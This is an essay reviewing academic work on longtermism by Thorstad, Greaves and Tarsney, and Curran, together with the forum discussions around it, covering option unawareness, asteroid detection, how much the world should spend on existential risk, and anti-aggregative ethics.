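People choose among the options they have thought of. Harris gives the example of throwing our shoes out of the window, an option we normally overlook. Thorstad imagines someone fleeing attackers down an alley who could burst a weak pipe and spray them with steam. If she never thinks of the pipe, she does nothing wrong by running. Harris infers that longtermism might be true of most choices in theory but false of most choices we actually make, because the best long-term option is often one we have not considered.

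Harris leaves out the step that connects option unawareness to the other two factors. Diminution and washing out apply to single options, but longtermism holds for a decision if even one of the available options is swamping. Suppose one option in 10,000 is swamping. A list of a dozen options then has roughly a 1 in 800 chance of including one, whereas a list of a million almost certainly includes many. Thorstad's example is a donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be seventeen children whose treatment on particular days would greatly improve the world's future, but the donor is choosing among half a dozen well-known charities.

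Greaves and MacAskill suggest that donors can pay for research to find better options. In his talk, Thorstad accepted this for extinction risk, where the stakes could justify spending trillions. He thought it would fail for a problem like intestinal worms, because examining millions of possible programmes could cost more than it was worth. Option unawareness therefore mainly limits people who have already settled on a cause.

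### An exception in a footnote

Thorstad tests his argument on two cases. One is the US Congress's decision in the 1990s to fund the Spaceguard Survey, which he thinks longtermism may well describe. The survey's benefits could last, since a species that avoids extinction can survive for a very long time. Astronomers can predict the paths of asteroids far ahead, and NASA scientists were willing to estimate the chance of an impact. To know whether success would be good, we need only decide whether humanity's survival is good. Congress also knew about the option. In his talk, Thorstad added that nearly all of the survey's long-term value comes through a single causal path, its effect on the chance of extinction from an impact, so nobody has to trace millions of other effects.

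The other case is preventing childhood blindness. Beckstead had suggested that its largest benefits might come from what the children go on to do for economic development or the course of history. Thorstad replies that one person rarely changes a nation's economy permanently. A child whose sight is saved might fight climate change or become one of the world's greatest polluters, and might support or oppose a world government. We do not even know whether a world government would be good.

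Harris omits the blindness case and puts the asteroid survey in his last footnote. The footnote is mostly accurate, though it says that preventing extinction "clearly" improves the future, while Thorstad says only that many theorists are cautiously optimistic. Thorstad devotes two of the paper's nine sections to the survey and uses it to show what a decision must be like for longtermism to hold. Because the summary's main text leaves the survey out, it doesn't show readers how to tell when its three reasons for doubt apply.

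The summary also states the conclusion more strongly than the working paper does. According to Harris, Thorstad argues that "most of our decisions" lack overwhelming long-term benefits, and that the remaining cases will be "rare exceptions". Thorstad writes that the limiting factors are "often present" and that the scope of the thesis "may be far narrower than often supposed". He allows that the thesis may be true and important in some decisions today. In his talk, he defended a "rarity thesis", which says that options with such benefits are rare. It follows that decisions including one of these options are rare only if people choose from a small number of options.

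The accepted version comes closer to Harris's wording. Thorstad now says that most options show rapid diminution and that the factors are probably present in most human decisions, although he still concludes only that the thesis is false in "many" of them. He also says that longtermists must show, case by case, that the factors are absent or do not matter. The accepted version drops the sentence Harris quotes about persistence studies, which said that the literature "may not provide strong support" for swamping. Thorstad now takes the literature to suggest that long-term effects far larger than short-term ones are highly unlikely.

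Harris also published a version of the summary in his newsletter. Reletter lists that version as "Is longtermism helpful?", which is a different question from the scope of longtermism. A view that applies to few decisions can be very helpful if those decisions include how governments and foundations spend large sums.

### Does extinction escape the limits?

Artūrs Kaņepājs, commenting on Harris's forum copy, thought that longtermists had already taken most of these concerns into account. He said they concentrate on extinction and similar permanent changes, which he called absorbing states because the world cannot leave them. Once the world enters one, the effect no longer fades and nobody needs a precise forecast of what comes next. tobytrem replied that much longtermist work is indeed about extinction, but that papers like Thorstad's are about whether longtermism has any wider implications.

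Kaņepājs is right that extinction is permanent. But humanity could survive now and still go extinct later, so the benefit of preventing extinction fades unless the risk later falls, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. We also need to know beforehand whether an action makes extinction less likely.

In the accepted version, Thorstad addresses this issue by replacing the blindness case with existential risk. He says effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the AI industry more careful about safety. They may instead have helped fund a company that will build dangerous systems. He also argues that prevention is unlikely to achieve much. If risk is high, this is for the reason he gave in "High risk, low reward", and if risk is low, a coming catastrophe will be hard to identify and prevent. The argument about low risk is less convincing, because he accepts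 that the asteroid survey may have been worth funding even though the risk was very small.

In Mathers's thread of May 2025, trammell objected that Greaves and MacAskill had answered the paper before Thorstad wrote it. They argue that a donation to improve asteroid detection today does more than twice as much good in the far future as the best global health charity does in the near future. If that is true and the donation does no near-term harm, more than half of the value of the best use of a dollar must lie in the far future. Thorstad's three factors do not affect this argument, since he accepts that asteroid detection is an exception to them. Longtermism would then hold whenever someone is free to give a dollar to any cause.

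Another commenter, titotal, replied that Thorstad regards asteroids as a special case and thinks his objections apply much more strongly to causes such as AI risk. Karthik Tadepalli asked why longtermists do not give their money to asteroid detection if the case for longtermism depends on it. He suspected that they were defending their actual priorities with an unrepresentative example. In response, trammell said that most longtermists think other causes are even better, and that Greaves and MacAskill chose asteroids because the benefits are easier to estimate. He was defending only the claim about scope, not work on AI.

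On that claim, trammell has the stronger argument, and Thorstad had already conceded the point. In his talk, Thorstad said that nothing in his paper should weaken the case for longtermism when a philanthropist today can support any cause. The working paper keeps only the example of Congress in the 1990s, and in the accepted version he grants even that only for the sake of argument. His limits still apply to a donor who is choosing between deworming programmes and does not have the option of funding an asteroid charity.

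The argument also depends on the future being very large, since further asteroid detection is less cost-effective than bednets under Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the future's size. A commenter, David T, offered two more reasons for doubt: asteroid detection may already have all the money it needs, and if advanced AI arrives within a few decades, it may destroy humanity or make today's telescopes irrelevant. Another commenter, trammell, replied that these were reasonable objections but that Thorstad had not made them in "The scope of longtermism".

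If the argument works for every dollar someone could donate, it may also apply to many decisions outside charity. Thorstad considers a person who buys a cheaper breakfast cereal to donate the savings to reducing existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney examine this extension of longtermism in more detail in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. Thorstad replies that such small choices would matter only if reducing existential risk were astronomically valuable, which he had disputed in "High risk, low reward".

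## Two papers that carried the debate on, 2022 to 2025: how far longtermism extends, and whether small claims add up

Hilary Greaves and the philosopher Christian Tarsney ask whether the far future should determine even what someone has for breakfast. Their paper appeared as a working paper in 2023 and later as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), the philosopher Emma Curran questions the step from what would do the most good to what we ought to do. She published a revised version as *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025). GPI's publication list marks no summary for either paper, and none of the four latest issues of Harris's newsletter shown on Reletter is about either one.

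### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves co-wrote "The case for strong longtermism". She and Tarsney assume for the sake of discussion that its argument works, and ask how much it proves. Its main examples are technologies that could end humanity, such as AI and engineered pathogens, and people who are free to put money or a career into making those technologies safer. The argument therefore supports only what they call minimal longtermism. This is the claim that, for the sake of the far future, it is extremely important that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to reducing these risks.

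Expansive longtermism adds three claims. The first is that there are many ways to greatly improve the far future. The second is that in nearly every decision people face today, one option is better than another mainly because of its far-future effects. The third is that the first two would probably stay true for decades even if more than half of world GDP went to helping the far future. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

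Greaves and Tarsney think the difference matters partly because it affects whether "longtermism" is a useful label. If reducing technological risks is the only reliable way to help the far future, talking about those risks is more informative than talking about longtermism, because the broader term could make hopeless projects look as promising as AI safety. The difference also affects whether longtermists should aim to transform society's morals or only to shift some government and charity budgets.

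### Other ways to help the far future

Extinction is permanent, so preventing it would clearly have lasting effects. Most other projects depend on long, speculative chains of cause and effect. Greaves and Tarsney look first at projects that reduce technological risks indirectly, such as better education, better forecasting and fewer conflicts between great powers. Their best-supported example comes from the researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who consider bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum in the International Health Regulations, which more than half of countries fail to meet. Even if the only benefit were a lower risk of extinction from pandemics, this would save more lives per dollar than bednets on most of the risk estimates the two researchers survey. Governments already put great effort into goals like education, so an extra dollar there may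 achieve little. But poor countries' health systems and long-range forecasting get less attention, and Greaves and Tarsney find a highly plausible case for giving some of these goals higher priority.

Greaves and Tarsney are also fairly positive about patient philanthropy, investing money now for altruists to spend much later. The economist Philip Trammell argues that most donors are impatient and so save too little for the causes they support. A government might seize the fund, or future trustees might misuse it. These risks lower the ideal amount of saving, but not to zero, and Greaves and Tarsney think some additional saving would very plausibly do good.

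They doubt the case for faster economic growth. Past a certain point, extra income adds little to wellbeing, and the Earth can support only so many people, so growth today mostly brings forward a plateau that humanity would reach anyway. It is also unclear whether growth reduces existential risk, as Aschenbrenner's model implies it does. If the values of the most powerful governments and companies are improving, faster growth could bring advanced AI before those values have improved enough.

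Settling space would raise the plateau itself. The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so an earlier start means a larger final population. Greaves and Tarsney think space settlement very probably adds to the list of worthwhile projects. These might include developing new propulsion systems or legal agreements that make settlement attractive to every country. They are much less sure about trying to permanently improve humanity's values or political institutions. People have competed to do this for thousands of years, no clear mechanism would make an improvement last, and any estimate of the benefits would be highly subjective.

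Most of the projects with a fairly strong case therefore reduce technological risks, directly or indirectly. The most plausible exceptions are patient philanthropy and space settlement, though both have some connection to existential risk. Patient donors may do the most good by funding safety work in the future. On a broad definition, never leaving Earth would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

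### Does breakfast matter?

Greaves and Tarsney agree with Thorstad that the usual argument does not apply to most decisions, but they emphasise a different reason. Thorstad's donor has not thought of the best options. In Greaves and Tarsney's example, a transport minister may know all about AI safety, but the courts or the rest of the government would stop her from spending the transport budget on it. Similarly, someone deciding between Cheerios and toast does not have the option of negotiating a nuclear arms treaty.

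Breakfast could still affect the far future indirectly. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a woman who has promised to give half of whatever is left in her account each month to an organisation working to prevent engineered pandemics. If she spends a dollar less on breakfast, the organisation gets 50 cents more. But this has more to do with her promise than with the far future. If she gave to a bednet charity instead, the 50 cents would buy nearly three days of somebody's life, assuming that $4,000 saves a person who lives another 60 years. Most people make no such promise, and many choices, such as where to sit at dinner, have no real financial effect on anyone.

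The "many levers" argument is more general. Economic growth, population, education and norms of tolerance probably each make some difference to the far future, and almost every choice slightly affects at least one of them. For example, a nutritious breakfast makes someone a little more productive at work, which adds a little to growth. If 10³⁰ future lives are at stake, even this small effect might matter more than how the breakfast tastes.

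Greaves and Tarsney call the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows how large the stakes are. Such weak effects may outweigh nearer ones if spending on existential risk is ten billion times as good as bednets, but may not if it is only ten or a hundred times as good. Thorstad is more willing to conclude that they do not, since he doubts that the stakes are astronomical and thinks that effects we cannot predict largely cancel in expectation. This cancellation is a serious problem for the many levers argument. Greaves and Tarsney say that the long-run benefits and harms of growth probably do not balance exactly, but they also judge options by the agent's own evidence. By that standard, someone with no idea which are greater has no far-future reason to prefer one breakfast to another, however high the stakes are.

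### How much should the world spend?

To see how far spending should rise, Greaves and Tarsney use a simple model in which all money goes either to reducing existential risk or to present consumption. Each doubling of spending on either adds a fixed amount of value. The world now spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, or 0.001% of its GDP. Let R be the good an extra dollar does when spent on reducing existential risk, divided by the good it does for someone living on $500 a year.

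Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would cost about 4% of world GDP. In this model the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so the best ratio of risk spending to consumption is R × 0.001% ÷ 4%, or R/4,000, and the best share of GDP for reducing risk is R/(R + 4,000). Greaves and Tarsney work out the cases where R is 10 and 10,000, and the same formula gives the share for other values of R.

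| R | Best share of GDP for reducing existential risk | Yearly consumption left per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25% | $12,470 |
| 100 | 2.4% | $12,200 |
| 1,000 | 20% | $10,000 |
| 4,000 | 50% | $6,250 |
| 10,000 | 71% | $3,570 |

Greaves and Tarsney illustrate minimal longtermism with spending below 2% of GDP, which corresponds to an R of about 80 or less. Expansive longtermism needs an R above 4,000. They report that some longtermists would put R at 10 or less and others at 10,000 or more. Earlier estimates differ just as widely. If bednets do as much good per dollar as cash for the very poor, Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate for AI safety gives an R of exactly 4,000. At the 20% risk per century in Thorstad's model, R is 2 and the best share of GDP to spend is 0.05%.

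The model's most radical results are its least reliable. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt have argued for returns of roughly this kind. But Cotton-Barratt's arguments cover only a middle range of spending, and 71% of GDP is 71,000 times what the world spends now. The model also assumes that people share the remaining consumption equally, so everyone would still have about seven times the income of the very poor.

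Greaves and Tarsney describe two worlds that could result from high spending on reducing risk. In the bleak one, most people work on asteroid deflection, AI safety or counterterrorism and live on rice and beans, with little healthcare and no money for the arts. In the more pleasant one, specialised safety work soon runs out of good uses for money, and the next best ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity. They find the bleak world somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel. That is a reason to doubt that such a world could last, but it does not show that specialised safety work would run out of good uses for money.

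They conclude that expansive longtermism may be true, but that the arguments for it are much weaker and more speculative than those for the minimal version. The two authors often lean different ways on the details. If the bleak world did turn out to be best, they would rather give up the principle that we must always do what is best than change their view of what is valuable.

### Late Train and the case against adding up claims

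Curran also distinguishes what is best from what we must do. She grants that longtermist projects usually do far more good in expectation than the alternatives, but argues that many of them are still impermissible if small claims cannot add up to outweigh large ones.

In Curran's example Late Train, a driverless train is about to kill an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it with a lever, but this will make all the passengers somewhat late. She thinks the bystander must pull the lever however many passengers there are. With enough passengers, the delays might add up to more harm than one death, though some philosophers deny that they ever could. Curran concentrates on those who accept that letting the man die might be the better outcome, but deny that the passengers' claims can combine to outweigh his. One of their reasons is that nobody experiences the total harm, since each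 passenger is only a little late. Another is that weighing such minor claims against a man's life disrespects him.

Adding up claims in this way is called aggregation. People who reject it completely compare claims one pair at a time and usually side with the person who has the strongest claim. Partial aggregation allows claims to add up only when each is strong enough compared with the claim on the other side. It can therefore favour saving ten people from quadriplegia over saving one from death, but it never favours the late passengers.

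### Ten patients or 100 million people

Curran applies these views to a case she calls Catastrophic Risk. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve this risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment. Everyone in the case is alive today, so it tests only how we should treat small risks. To extend the result to future people, Curran assumes that they have the same kind of claims on us as anyone else, and sets aside the problem that our choices affect who will exist.

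When the outcome is uncertain, we can measure the strength of a claim in two ways. Ex ante, it depends on how much an option improves a particular person's prospects. Ex post, we consider the claims people would have in each possible outcome, and discount them by how unlikely that outcome is. Curran's working paper illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five. Five other people are healthy, but one of them will certainly develop the disease, and nobody knows which. Giving each of them one dose would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest claim, because he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a one-in-five risk. Ex post, the two sides have equal claims, because one person will die whichever option we choose.

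Judged ex ante, Arthur should treat the patients. Treatment takes each of them from certain death to almost certain survival, while the research improves everyone else's chance of survival by only five in ten million. (Curran describes the others' claim as one against a one-in-a-million risk, but by her own definition only the reduction counts.) The patients' claims prevail if claims can never add up. They also prevail under partial aggregation, provided that such a small reduction in risk is irrelevant to a claim against near-certain death.

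Curran tests relevance by asking whether someone could refuse to suffer the smaller harm when suffering it would spare another person the larger one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. Most people would agree that he must cross, so she concludes that his tiny risk is irrelevant to the child's large one, as a headache would be. This seems right for one person. But if 100 million people each had to take a five-in-ten-million risk to save the same ten patients, about 50 of them would die, and it is much less clear that they would all have to accept the risk.

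### Why it matters whether people die together

If the risks were independent, looking at the choice ex post would strengthen the case for Arthur's research. About 100 people would then die without the research and about 50 with it. If we number the possible deaths from first to last, a tenth death is almost certain either way, but a 75th is almost certain without the research and very unlikely with it. The claims for roughly the 65th to the 80th deaths are nearly as strong as the patients' claims, and these alone outnumber the patients. Curran accepts that, in this version, partial aggregation can favour the research.

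The risk of an AI catastrophe is different, because either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, so the first death, the 75th and the last are equally likely. The research reduces the chance of each by only five in ten million. This leaves 100 million very weak claims, which Curran thinks are irrelevant when compared with the patients' claims. Arthur could not tell the patients that he was letting them die to save fifty other people, because he would be almost certain that the research would save nobody.

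This is a reason to treat two projects differently even when they have the same expected value. But whether a project is justified then depends on how we divide up our choices. One flood barrier may never save anyone, while a country's precautions against hundreds of separate disasters will almost certainly save someone. By Curran's reasoning, a government might be able to justify the whole programme to dying patients but not any single part of it. She acknowledges that her argument very plausibly rules out some work on natural disasters, and that critics may take this as evidence against anti-aggregative theories.

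### What changed in the 2025 article

The published article keeps the argument and its conclusion, but drops the medicine example and makes the train's passengers "somewhat late" instead of "very late". Curran now specifies that the target is the case for longtermism based on doing good for others, so the article does not address any self-interested reasons we may have to protect the future. Curran also adds a section on two objections.

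One objection is that longtermists care about risks much larger than one in a million. Curran replies that the size of the original risk matters less than how much we can reduce it, and that we can rarely change the far future with much certainty. She allows exceptions, such as leaving money in trust, so her argument may not count against patient philanthropy. She adds that future people's claims might deserve extra weight if those people are likely to be badly off.

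Her reply works better for individual donors than for governments. If several governments together cut a 10% risk of extinction to 8%, everyone's chance of survival would rise by two percentage points. It is far from obvious that a person must accept a 2% risk of death to save a stranger, so on her own test, claims of this size might be relevant and so could add up.

The other objection is about the order of the steps. If Arthur decided which claims were relevant before discounting them, the 100 million possible deaths would all be relevant, and together they would outweigh the ten. Curran answered this in a footnote in 2022 and now discusses it in the main text. She imagines a new flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we judged relevance first, the passengers' convenience could never count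 against a possible death, and we would have to ban the route however small the risk. This is a strong objection to changing the order, but it does not show that discounting first gives the right answer about catastrophes.

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran makes a parallel argument that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, a moral theory on which our actions must be justifiable to each person they affect. GPI's working papers also include one by the philosopher Karri Heikkinen on the conflict between strong longtermism and anti-aggregative views.

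### The forum summary and Richard Chappell's question

Someone other than Harris wrote a detailed summary of the 2022 version on the EA Forum. It belongs to a series called *Global Priorities Institute Working Paper Summaries*, on papers that the author believed nobody else had summarised. A commenter calls the author Nicholas, but another summary in the series appears under the name Noah Varley in the forum's list of posts on global priorities research.

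The summary covers the complete rejection of aggregation and then partial aggregation, each from the ex ante and ex post perspectives, and clearly explains why independent deaths would change the result under partial aggregation. It is less accurate on Late Train, where it calls the verdict that we must save the man, even though letting him die would be better, "problematic". Curran accepts that verdict and finds the opposite conclusion, that we should let him die, unacceptable.

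Harris also reports that the argument can work in reverse. Someone who is sure that we may try to prevent catastrophes could conclude that anti-aggregative theories give too little weight to high stakes and are impractical. The summary ends with Curran's suggestion that perhaps no moral theory can consistently support saving the man on the track and permit work on catastrophic risks. A much shorter summary, in *Mini summaries of GPI papers*, gives only the lesson that people who are sceptical about aggregation should also be sceptical about longtermism.

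In the comments on the longer summary, the philosopher Richard Chappell asked why ex post claims involve probabilities. Either 100 million people die or nobody does, so he thought the verdict should depend on what actually happens. Another commenter replied that without discounting, we could not cure someone's horrible migraine if doing so carried a 1 in 100 billion chance of killing a bystander. Chappell then asked why a harm that never happens should create a claim. He guessed that the purpose was to guide decisions before anyone knows the outcome. The commenter confirmed this and added that the term "ex post" can be misleading.

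The answer explains why the method uses probabilities, but Chappell had a point when he called this intermediate perspective "a bit unstable". The ex post approach is attractive because it focuses on the deaths that would actually occur rather than on each person's prospects. But when a catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, discounting each death separately gives the same tiny numbers as the ex ante approach, and the method no longer counts the 100 million deaths together, even though they would occur together.
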